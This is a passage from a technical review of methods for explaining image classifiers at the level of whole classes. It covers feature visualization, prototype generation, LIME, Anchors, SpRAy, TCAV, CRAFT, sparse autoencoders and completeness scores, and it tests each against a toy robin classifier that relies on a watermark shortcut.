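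They then looked for something similar in an ordinary Inception-V1. For every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations produced by two images. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the typical similarity between two photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, pictures generated by the method of Olah and colleagues were about as similar to photographs of their own class as photographs of different classes are to each other. The similarity rose only in the last third.

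Geirhos and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. A clean drawing of a beak on an empty background would also cause unusual activations, but it might still be an excellent exemplar. They allow for such differences in the earliest layers but expect agreement in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The lack of agreement there is a good reason not to trust the pictures without further evidence.

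### What the extremes of a function reveal

Their theorem asks how much a perfect search could reveal. Treat a class score as a function $f$ that gives every image a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the search returns the image with the highest value, the image with the lowest, and both values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Someone then has to predict $f(x)$ for new images. They could ignore the pictures and always guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than

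$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For every $f$, there is another function of the same kind that has the same two extreme images and values, and for which the prediction is off by at least this much somewhere. This holds for functions in general, and also within narrower kinds: neural networks, networks trained to minimise their errors, piecewise linear functions and monotonic functions. For all of these, the pictures can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image scores nearer the maximum or the minimum.

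If the robin classifier is monotonic, adding a property never takes the label "robin" away. For five properties, there are 7,579 such rules, not counting the two that give every picture the same label. Image Z has the highest score and the blank picture the lowest under all 7,579, so a search that returned these two images would eliminate none of them.

The highest and lowest points of a weighted sum of two inputs also don't determine its values elsewhere. Both $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ are highest at $(1,1)$ and lowest at $(0,0)$, but at $(1,0)$ the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. The guarantee does hold for constant functions and for straight lines in one input. Someone who knows that the function changes slowly enough can also answer the question about top and bottom.

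This theorem covers the worst case, in which the viewer must predict the function's output for every possible input, sees only the two extreme images, and knows nothing about the function except what kind it is. A birdwatcher who looks at a generated beak has other knowledge to draw on, and ten varied pictures contain more information than two. Generated pictures may therefore still be informative in practice, but the theorem shows that the information must come from something other than the fact that a score is at its maximum.

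### A reply with more natural activations

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, respond that the unnatural activations come from one method, not from generated pictures in general. Both worked for Leap Laboratories, a company that sold a tool of this kind. Their method adjusts pixels directly instead of Fourier components. They first make a picture that the classifier rates as about equally likely to belong to any class. They then raise the class score while randomly moving, turning and resizing the picture and penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

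They tested 11 classes in two networks. For each class, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs and used the same rank correlation to measure how closely other images matched this average.

| Average over all layers | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

These figures rebut the idea that a picture generated for a class must cause activations unlike those of photographs. But scoring above real photographs is less impressive than it looks, because any one photograph has an unusual background or angle that moves it away from the average. A picture with only typical features can easily be closer. Tagade and Rumbelow also chose their settings by trying 125 combinations of movements and keeping the one that produced the goldfish most similar to real ones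 on this same measure. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, but the pictures still depend partly on real data, and the method was partly tuned to the measure used to test it.

They respond to the theorem by correctly pointing out that ordinary test sets have the same weakness, since two models can agree on every test image and differ on a new one. They sensibly present the pictures as a complement to test sets, and they acknowledge that they do not address fooling circuits. Their measure also does not reveal omissions, because a picture can cause entirely typical activations and still show only one of a class's decision features.

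Their attempts to find biases are more useful. The picture for "academic gown" in ResNet-18 prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on people with darker skin. They collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet, and the network was right for 72.5% of the lighter-skinned people and 60% of the darker-skinned ones. But 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number, so the samples can't have been exactly as described, and with samples of about this size a gap of 12.5 points could easily be due to chance. The picture for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, showed a much fainter face, which suggested that a visible face might lead the network to confuse the cap with the gown. The network recognised 92.3% of caps in photographs without a face and 70.5% in photographs with one, and the average probability it gave to "academic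 gown" was 0.05 without a face and 0.25 with one.

In both cases, a generated picture suggested a hypothesis, which was then tested with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this approach, using generated pictures to explore and other methods to confirm. But exploration can fail when a class has many features. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) covers attempts to discover features that the organisers had planted in a network. It notes that Tagade and Rumbelow's method would probably need larger batches of pictures and careful adjustment of the diversity term when the network has learned many natural features for the same class. The search can reach a high score using those natural features instead of the planted ones.

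### Generated pictures against real photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn more from generated pictures than from photographs. They showed people reference images for one channel of a network and asked which of two new photographs would strongly activate that channel. People were right 82% of the time with pictures made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and 92% of the time with photographs that strongly activate the channel. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

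This comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the images people had to judge were photographs too. It also doesn't test the main advantage claimed for generated images, that they separate the features that activate a unit from those that only appear alongside them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tried to test that in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants had to decide which of two patches, placed over a photograph, would change a unit's activation more. They were right 60% of the time without reference images, and about two-thirds of the time with either generated images or photographs.

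Both experiments tested units inside a network, not whole classes, and both used a method from 2017. Their results still make the case for generated pictures weaker than it is in theory, because even if the pictures isolate causes, that doesn't seem to help people.

### Matching photographs instead of maximising a score

Newer methods produce much clearer pictures, partly because they no longer maximize the score. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) start from 50 real photographs of the class and try to make a picture whose activations have the same distribution. For each channel, they sort the activations at all positions in each photograph from lowest to highest, then average the sorted lists. Suppose a channel for beaks has only four positions and the averaged list is 0, 0, 1, 5. A generated picture with activations of 4, 7, 5 and 6 contains too many beaks. The method matches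 the values by rank, so it pushes the 7 towards 5, the 6 towards 1, and the other two towards 0, which leaves one beak.

The table compares the pictures with those of older methods on a ResNet-50. It gives the percentage of pictures that the ResNet-50 itself and a separate CLIP model assigned to the intended class. "Fourier" is the method of Olah and colleagues, MACO is a later refinement of it, and DeepInversion combines the class score with statistics stored in the network.

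| Pictures | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | 29.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 |
| Real photographs | not given | 69.1 |

The network assigned most of the Fourier and MACO pictures to another class, although the search optimised for the intended class's score. Raising one class's raw score does not stop another's from rising further. The network classified MACO's picture of a Maltese dog, for example, as "silky terrier", with "coral reef" in second place.

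The theorem about extremes doesn't apply to VITAL's pictures, because they don't maximise anything. But activations that are common in photographs of a class need not affect its score, so VITAL would draw leaves for the robin classifier. Görgün and colleagues can reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the class, though they don't do so for their standard class images. When they used the weighting for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, only the cap and the colour of its spores remained. They describe this as a trade-off between pictures that people find easy to interpret and pictures that are faithful to the network's reasoning.

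In another experiment, they mixed 20 photographs from other classes into the reference set. The classifier was unchanged and still labelled 99.9% of the new pictures correctly, but CLIP now recognised only 47.3% of them. Part of what a viewer sees in such a picture therefore comes from the choice of reference photographs. For three classes, Görgün and colleagues also generated one picture for each of ten clusters of training photographs, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done nine years earlier.

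In a study of 58 people, participants rated VITAL's pictures higher than those of other methods and described them in words closer to the class name. In another study, 42 people took a multiple-choice test based on earlier work. For four classes, they were always right with VITAL and DeepInversion, compared with 93% of the time with MACO and 90% with Fourier. Neither study compared the generated pictures with real photographs as explanations, so it isn't known whether VITAL would reverse the result of Borowski and colleagues.

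### Pictures from an image generator

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind EPIC, goes further towards realism by taking its prototypes from FLUX, a large model that makes pictures from written prompts. It therefore doesn't need the classifier's training data, which hospitals and banks often can't share. It first has FLUX draw a picture for every class name, and gives each channel of the classifier the name whose picture has the highest purity for that channel. To raise the purity further, it then alternates between mixing the channels, as in EPIC, and adjusting the numbers that encode each channel's prompt. One penalty keeps the prompt close to the original words, and another keeps the pictures for a channel from looking alike. Finally, it explains a photograph as EPIC does, but with generated pictures in place of training images.

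FLUX supplies everything that can appear in these prototypes, although Borycki and colleagues describe them as coming directly from the classifier's weights. They acknowledge that the method may fail for anything far from what FLUX has learned to draw, and that specialised fields would need their own generator. The method also ties prototypes to class names, which adds to the difficulty. A channel that responds to traces of JPEG compression would probably get an attractive picture of some object, because no class name describes the traces and FLUX is unlikely to draw them.

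Their user study doesn't show whether the pictures reflect the classifier. Participants saw a photograph and two sets of pictures, one that started from the most strongly activated class names and one from random class names. They correctly chose the better match 73% of the time on ImageNet. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. More importantly, anyone can match a photograph of a tortoise with a generated picture of a tortoise, so people could do well even if adjusting the prompts had contributed nothing.

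## Explaining a whole class

A prototype or a generated picture usually shows one way of getting a high score. To find others, someone has to examine many images of the class, and the number they examine limits which features they can find. If a decision feature appears in a share $p$ of the class's images, the probability that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen images contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

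If a feature appears in 2% of a class's images, a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including it at least once, and it takes 149 images to reach 95%. Researchers often build explanations from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs per class. None of the 50 in its carton class has a watermark.

One image with the feature may not be enough to reveal it, because some programs group similar images and discard groups with fewer than, say, five members. If 2% of images have the feature, a sample of 50 has only a 0.3% chance of including at least five of them. It takes about 455 images to raise that chance to 95%.

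The robin training set from earlier is a convenient test case. All its pictures show a breast and beak, most show leaves, 10% show a watermark and none show a feeder. A good method should find the watermark.

### Choosing which explanations to show

Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, also proposed a way to choose which of its explanations a person should see. They call it *submodular pick*. Let $w_{ij}$ be the size of the weight that LIME gives to feature $j$ in image $i$. The overall importance of the feature is

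$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_{ij}} ,$$

and the value of a set of images is the sum of $I_j$ over all the features that have a weight in at least one of them. The program repeatedly adds the image that increases this value most. Each image adds less as the set grows, a property called submodularity, which guarantees that this simple procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

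The unweighted version of LIME's equation gives the breast and the beak 1/2 each for robins without a watermark. For watermarked robins, it gives the watermark 3/4 and the breast and beak 1/4 each. The program picks a watermarked picture first because it covers three features, while the others cover two. A single random choice would pick a watermarked picture only 10% of the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on text. Volunteers judged which of two classifiers would do better on new documents. They were right 89% of the time with LIME explanations chosen by submodular pick and 80% with randomly chosen ones. Photographs are harder because each patch of pixels belongs to one photograph, whereas the same word can occur in many documents. Applying the method to photographs requires a way to identify patches that show the same feature, which the team left for later work.

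LIME's weights also don't indicate which other images an explanation applies to. The same researchers' later method, Anchors, addresses this with two numbers. An anchor is a condition $A$ that the explained image $I$ meets, such as "these patches are visible". Its *precision* is the probability that another image $J$ that meets the condition gets the same label, and its *coverage* is the share of images that meet it:

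$$\text{precision} = \Pr\big[f(J)=f(I)\mid A(J)\big], \qquad \text{coverage} = \Pr\big[A(J)\big].$$

The program adds parts to the condition one at a time and samples altered images until it can establish with high statistical confidence that the precision exceeds a threshold, often 95%. Among conditions that pass, it selects the one with the highest coverage.

If all 32 kinds of image are equally common, the anchor for image A is "breast and beak", with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%. The breast alone has a precision of 87.5%, so it would be the anchor if the precision threshold were 85%. For image Z, the anchor is the watermark, with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%.

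In the team's user tests, people who saw anchors predicted a model's answers more precisely than people who saw LIME's equations. The tests used tables of data and questions about pictures, not image classes. Coverage is much less informative for photographs, because almost no other photograph contains exactly the same patch. An anchor made of pixels therefore has a coverage close to zero until someone gives the patch a name, such as "beak".

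### Clustering saliency maps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compare whole saliency maps instead of patches. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from people. Researchers use the name for classifiers that get the right answer through a shortcut.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) first makes a saliency map for every image of a class. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through the network, dividing the class score among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels, so that the pixel values add up to the score. SpRAy then measures how similar each pair of maps is and looks for groups of maps that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities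 suggest how many groups there are. A person then looks at the maps in each group to work out what they have in common.

The team applied SpRAy to horse photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that isn't a neural network. SpRAy found four groups of maps, which highlighted:

- the horse and its rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
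- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in wide photographs

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, usually in the lower left corner. Cutting it out greatly weakened the evidence for "horse", and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". The output of a neural network trained on the same collection hardly changed when the tag was removed.

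The source tag accounts for two of the four groups because it appears in different places in upright and wide photographs. The number of groups can therefore differ from the number of features. Two features in the same place, such as the colour and texture of a breast, would probably produce only one group.

The tag was common enough to find by hand, since ten random horse photographs have an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. SpRAy was more useful for aeroplanes. The neural network needed square pictures, so the software had padded the edges of the others. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had examined maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, but the aeroplane maps formed clearly separate groups, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. A viewer can therefore miss a feature even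 when it is present in the sample and marked on the map.

Shapley values would split the robin pictures into two groups. In the watermarked pictures, the watermark gets 2/3 and the breast and beak get 1/6 each, while in the other pictures the breast and beak get 1/2 each. If the maps were made by covering one property at a time, the watermarked pictures would have blank maps. They would still form a group, but their maps would not show that the classifier used the watermark.

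*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger collections by plotting the images in two dimensions, so that people can look for groups without relying only on the eigenvalues. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used the method to find the few training images in which a shortcut and the class disagree, but report that it struggles when the features are complex or the groups of such images are very small. A person is also most likely to miss small groups.

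### One formula for each class

A cluster of maps still needs someone to interpret it. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, avoid this step by working with photographs in which people have already outlined and named the objects. They express the explanation of a class as a formula of the same form as the robin classifier's rule, known as *monotone disjunctive normal form*. In symbols, that rule is

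$$\Phi_{\text{robin}} = W \lor (B \land K) \lor (B \land G),$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and".

Their program first explains each photograph separately, with a beam search like that of Shitole and colleagues, but over whole objects instead of patches. It counts a combination of objects as sufficient if it restores at least 95% of the original class score while the other objects are blurred. The program keeps only the minimal combinations.

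To explain a whole class, the method chooses the combination of features that explains the most photographs, removes those photographs, and repeats until none are left. No known algorithm always finds the shortest formula for the class quickly, but this greedy procedure gets reasonably close.

The procedure would miss the robins' watermark. The combination "breast and beak" is sufficient in every training picture, including the watermarked ones, so it covers the whole class and the program stops. The search of individual pictures finds that the watermark alone is sufficient in 10% of them, but the class formula omits it because "breast and beak" already covers those pictures. Unlike this procedure, which is designed to cover images, submodular pick is designed to cover features, so it selected a watermarked picture first. Someone looking for shortcuts should therefore keep every combination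 the search finds, even though this makes the formula longer.

Vasu and colleagues tested two networks, VGG-19 and a vision transformer, on types of scene and on objects with labelled parts. Most sufficient combinations had about three elements. For "bedroom", the combinations that explained at least 3% of the photographs were:

| Combination | Share of bedroom photographs |
|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
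| wall and bed | 25% |
| wall and background | 7% |
| wall and sofa | 5% |
| wall | 4% |
| wall and floor and bed | 3% |

As Vasu and colleagues explain, this formula summarises what was sufficient in different photographs. It is not a logical rule in the ordinary sense, since "bed, or wall and bed" would then mean the same as "bed", and the entry "wall" would make almost every room a bedroom. A bed alone restored the score in some photographs but not in others. Why a wall would ever be enough is less clear. One possible reason is that the program blurs the other objects instead of removing them, so the soft shape of a bed may still be visible.

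*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies the strict requirement of abductive explanations to a whole class, so every input that satisfies the class's formula must belong to the class. A formula built from sampled photographs doesn't guarantee this. It also leaves out features that count against the class, as do the sufficient sets it comes from.

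The percentages in the table add up to 70%, so at least 30% of the bedrooms depend on combinations too rare to appear in it. Vasu and colleagues report that about 20 combinations explained about 85% of new photographs for "bedroom" and "street". Their single ordered list of rules for all classes gave the same label as the vision transformer for 76% of new scenes and 53% of new objects. For scenes, 76% is a better measure of how much of the transformer's behaviour the rules explain than the paper's figure of about 85%. The paper gives the higher figure because the transformer is only about 90% accurate, but Vasu and colleagues compared the rules with the transformer's labels, not the correct ones.

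Other methods build rules from objects in the picture or units in the network. *POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2022) looks for patterns such as "if bed then bedroom", which apply when a picture contains a bed and the bed's region matters to the classification. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turns units in the network's last layer into rule conditions and tests which visible features make each unit respond. Rules built from units don't depend on a list of named objects, but someone still has to work out what each unit responds to.

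### Explanations too long to read

A detailed explanation of a large network may contain thousands of rules, and Vasu and Mangannavar argue that people seldom want to read them all. Their tool, *GLARE*, stores the explanations of individual photographs in a database. A language model translates a user's question, such as how many bedroom classifications depend on both a bed and a wall, into a database query. The user gets a short answer with statistics and example photographs.

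The version with nine billion weights returned the right result for 95% of 500 questions of the kinds it was trained on, compared with 74% for a program that looked for fixed phrases. On 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or structure, it was right only 35% of the time. Almost all the wrong queries still ran, because the model tended to choose the closest type of query it was trained on. The paper calls this "graceful degradation", but it means a user can get a plausible answer to a different question. The database also contains only objects that people have labelled, so it can't reveal a watermark that nobody labelled.

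Much of the length comes from combinations of features, since even one input can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that, by contrast, there is only one smallest set of features that determines the label of *every* input. For the robin classifier, this set is the watermark, breast, beak and feeder. A list of all the features can therefore be much shorter than a list of all the combinations, but it doesn't show how the features combine, which the viewers of image Z also needed to know.

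### Directions for concepts

Instead of combining explanations of pictures, one can look for concepts in the network's activations. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts with a concept that a person has chosen. For "stripes", the person collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The direction $v$ at right angles to the boundary represents stripes. For each picture of a zebra, the program checks whether moving the activations $a$ slightly in this direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of class images for which it would:

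$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class images with } \nabla_a S_c \cdot v > 0}{\text{number of class images}} .$$

This makes the explanation apply to a class, and the concept can be something without a location, such as a colour. But the method relies on gradients, so saturation is a problem. In the smooth version of the robin classifier, with one direction for each property, the breast and beak have TCAV scores of 90%, while the watermark has a score of 0%. In pictures with a breast and beak, adding a watermark can't raise the class score further, and in watermarked pictures nothing can. A user who suspected the watermark and tested for it would wrongly conclude that it didn't matter. Real class scores usually have no fixed ceiling, so the effect is likely to be weaker there.

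TCAV also can't find a concept that nobody has thought of. CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, extracts concepts automatically. It cuts photographs of a class into smaller pieces and puts the activations for each piece in one row of a matrix $A$. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this as

$$A \approx UV, \qquad U \ge 0,\ V \ge 0 .$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a piece contains. Since the numbers can't be negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts.

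CRAFT measures each concept's importance by weakening several concepts at once by random amounts and calculating how much of the variation in the class score involves that concept. This can detect features that substitute for each other. In a watermarked photo of a robin, for example, weakening the watermark changes the score whenever the breast is also weak. In the team's tests, CRAFT's explanations helped participants understand a classifier in two of three scenarios.

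Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, reverse the order and measure importance before extracting concepts. They take up to 60 photographs that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not. At each position in a hidden layer, they estimate how much the activations contribute to the class score. They set negative contributions to zero, weight the remaining activations by importance, and factorise the result into six concepts. To display a concept, they search all 50,000 validation photographs for the small crops with the most similar activations.

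Their test joins the best crop for each of the six concepts into one tall picture and checks whether the network assigns it to the class. A harder version uses only crops from photographs that the network had assigned to other classes. For "basketball", these came from pictures labelled as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and, twice, a volleyball. The network labelled the combined picture "basketball". The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for which the test succeeded, using concepts from the last convolutional layer.

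| Network | Crops from any photograph | Crops only from other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 92.5 | 65.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes | 72.8 | 42.9 |

Success means that the six crops together are sufficient for the label, not that all six matter or that no others do. If one crop contained the robin's watermark, the test would succeed whatever the other five showed. The researchers also chose the number six themselves. A sample of 60 photographs has only a 70% chance of including a feature that appears in 2% of a class, but including misclassified photographs is a useful precaution because a watermarked bus labelled "robin" would show the watermark without the bird.

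In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) start with the saliency maps that a ResNet-34 can produce for a single photograph, about 8,000 in all, one for each unit. They keep the strongest maps, combine them into ten by matrix factorisation, and group similar maps from different photographs of the class. With their settings, each group had at least five maps and each class had at most seven groups. The ten maps are a thirtieth of the number first selected, and the team reports only a slight loss of quality.

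The measure of quality was how well the maps matched marks that ornithologists use, such as a wing patch, in 300 photographs of five species. This is a good test of whether the network and the experts use the same features, but it can't show whether the summary has left out a shortcut, because experts wouldn't have marked one. With a limit of five maps, the summary is also likely to drop a rare feature as an outlier.

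In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) sort the activations from all classes into 32 groups, then list separately the groups that occur in every image of a class and those that occur only in some. For handwritten sevens, five groups that occurred in every image helped to raise the network's confidence, including groups for the horizontal stroke and the lower diagonal. In the robin training set, the breast and beak would be on the first list and the watermark on the second. The leaves would also be listed, so a test is still needed to show which of the listed features affect the score.

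### Sparse autoencoders

Factorisation with six concepts forces a choice between combining features and leaving some out. The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder can hold thousands. With directions $d_k$, the autoencoder approximates each set of activations as

$$a \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k ,$$

where $b$ is a constant and nearly all of the weights $z_k$ are zero for any one image. Training balances the accuracy of this approximation against the number or total size of the weights.

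Researchers usually train one dictionary on images from all classes, which helps with rare features. A watermark that appears on 2% of robins may also appear on cartons, buses and brooms, so the autoencoder trains on many more examples of it. Researchers still have to find out which directions affect the "robin" score.

A dictionary entry is a list of numbers, so researchers usually interpret it by displaying the image patches where it is most active. But in a vision transformer, an entry may be active at a patch of sky because of a beak elsewhere in the picture. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) therefore trace each active entry back to the pixels that caused its response and interpret it from those pixels. They report that this works even for entries whose activity is scattered across the picture.

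The collection contains one activation vector from each of 50,000 images, chosen in proportion to its effect on the output, which keeps plain sky and grass from dominating the data. But if the images come equally from 1,000 classes, there are only 50 vectors per class. A feature that appears in 2% of a class's images, but is seldom the most influential thing in the picture, could easily be missing from that class's vectors.

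### How the choice of images affects the concepts

Concept methods look for concepts in a set of images called a probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They used two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20K and Pascal, to explain the same ResNet-18, which was trained to recognise 365 types of scene. For each type of scene, they fitted a linear equation that predicted the network's label from the objects present. The table shows some of the objects with the largest weights.

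| Scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Both columns use the same network. Some differences are unsurprising, since an equation can't include an ice rink if none of the photographs show one. The collections also contain objects in different proportions. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20K's.

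TCAV's directions also changed between collections. For 32 concepts that occurred in both, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet each direction was usually good at detecting its concept in its own collection. A direction can therefore detect ceilings well, for example, without being the one the network uses for ceilings.

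Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images similar to the training images, which is sensible for describing ordinary behaviour. An engineer searching for shortcuts also needs images that show one feature without another that normally accompanies it, such as a watermark without a bird.

They also found that many concepts were harder to detect than the classes they were supposed to explain. The five concepts with the most weight for "bathroom" included a toilet, a shower and a bathtub, and a simple classifier trained on network activations detected each of the five less reliably than the network recognised bathrooms. They argue that a concept used to explain a class should be easier to learn than the class itself. The results give reason to doubt that the network uses such concepts, but they don't rule it out. The network could combine weak evidence of a toilet with weak evidence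 of a shower and recognise the room more reliably than either object.

They also studied how many concepts people can use. In an experiment, 125 participants looked at pictures, identified which concepts were present, and predicted which of four labels the classifier had chosen.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 65% | 17 seconds |
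| 16 concepts | 61% | 63% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 64% | 46 seconds |
| 10 example photographs | not tested | 60% | 12 seconds |

Participants took longer when they were given more concepts, and their predictions didn't improve, partly because they recognised a smaller share of the concepts. The concept lists were barely better than ten photographs without any explanation. When asked to balance simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred between 8 and 32 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, far fewer than the thousands of entries in a typical sparse autoencoder. However, the participants had little experience of machine learning, and an engineer might be willing to work through a longer list.

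### Tracing concepts through the layers

A list of concepts doesn't show how the network computes them or combines them into a label. Kim, Han and Kwak connect concepts in different layers in a graph. Each link uses integrated gradients to estimate how much a concept in an earlier layer contributes to one in a later layer. They tested several ways of estimating this contribution by adding and removing concepts, and integrated gradients agreed best with the results. The graph can show the main route to a correct label or to a mistake. But its links are attributions, so they have the weakness that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. A large value doesn't reliably indicate what would happen if the earlier concept became slightly stronger.

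Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that no collection of separate explanation methods is enough to understand a complex network. Understanding it also requires knowing its *functional organisation*, meaning which parts do what and how they work together. They distinguish this "holistic" understanding from the "global" methods in the technical literature, most of which describe only one aspect of a whole model. They argue that researchers should use mechanistic interpretability, which studies networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing them into working parts, testing each part and checking how the parts interact.

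One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, which labelled an apple as a phone when someone stuck a note with the word "phone" on it. A saliency map could mark the note, but it wouldn't explain why the word outweighed the fruit. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this, one can predict the same mistake for other objects and words. Mann links class-level understanding to such predictions, so the example supports Kästner and Crook's view that knowing a model's parts can provide that understanding.

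The main case is the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 by Chris Olah and colleagues. The team traced the detectors' inputs through five early layers with about 50,000 weights. Simple edge detectors combine to detect short lines, and these line detectors combine with early curve detectors to detect full curves. The team used artificial curves of different colours to rule out that the curve detectors only recognised particular curved objects. They then set the weights of a new network by hand according to their explanation, and it responded much like the original, a demanding test that few explanations of classifiers have passed.

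To explain the class "robin" as the curve study explained curve detection, researchers would have to continue through the remaining layers and follow every route to the class score. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that this takes more time and labour than applying a ready-made method, but they argue that the stakes sometimes justify the extra effort, especially where it is impossible to test every kind of input. The curve study makes their proposal credible for one component, but it doesn't show that the work would be manageable for a class with dozens of decision features.

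Tracing the inputs to a network's units would reduce the dependence on sampled images, if it were manageable. For example, a robin classifier might have a unit that responds to either a beak or a feeder. Someone who traced that unit would find two inputs, even if every robin in the training set had a beak and none had a feeder. They would still need pictures of feeders from elsewhere to learn that the unfamiliar input responds to feeders.

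## Testing whether an explanation leaves features out

Calculating an explanation's feature coverage requires a full list of the class's decision features, and anyone with that list would hardly need the explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem for single images in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*. Only someone who already understood the network completely could say how much each pixel really contributes. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, covers several ways to check that the features an attribution marks do matter, but its search found no way to measure how many the attribution leaves out.

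Researchers therefore look for omissions indirectly. They check whether the explanation is enough to reproduce the classifier's outputs, whether the classifier still assigns the same label after everything the explanation names is removed, whether the explanation reveals a deliberately planted feature, or whether it helps people predict what the classifier will do.

### Recovering the classifier's predictions

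If a list of features omits nothing important, someone who knows only which of those features an image has should be able to work out its label. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a score for lists of concepts. Each concept is a direction in the activations of one layer. For every part of an image $x$, the software measures how far the activations point in each concept's direction and sets small values to zero. A small auxiliary network $g$ tries to rebuild the layer's activations from these concept scores, $v(x)$, and the classifier's own remaining layers, $h$, turn the result into a label. The completeness score is

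$$\eta = \frac{\max_g \Pr\big[\,y = \text{label from } h(g(v(x)))\,\big] - a_0}{\Pr\big[\,y = f(x)\,\big] - a_0},$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $f(x)$ is the classifier's label and $a_0$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the classifier loses no accuracy when it has only the concepts to work with.

This test can be very sensitive. In one of the paper's examples, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of features is present, and each feature appears in half the images. Someone who knows all but one of the features can only guess the label, so $\eta$ stays at 0 until the list includes every feature.

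The robin classifier is the opposite case. Suppose half the images show robins with a breast and beak, 2% show buses with a watermark, and the rest show neither. The classifier labels the buses "robin", so its accuracy is 98%. A list that contains only the breast, beak and feeder is enough to label every image correctly, which gives

$$\eta = \frac{1 - 0.5}{0.98 - 0.5} \approx 1.04 .$$

The list omits the watermark, a feature the classifier uses to make decisions, yet scores above 100%. Adding the watermark wouldn't raise the score, because the watermark helps predict only the classifier's mistakes.

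The score is flawed because it compares predictions with the correct labels. The classifier that Yeh and colleagues studied correctly labeled 90% of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. A concept list that also led to the correct label 90% of the time would score 1, even if the errors were on different photographs and the two sets of labels therefore differed 20% of the time.

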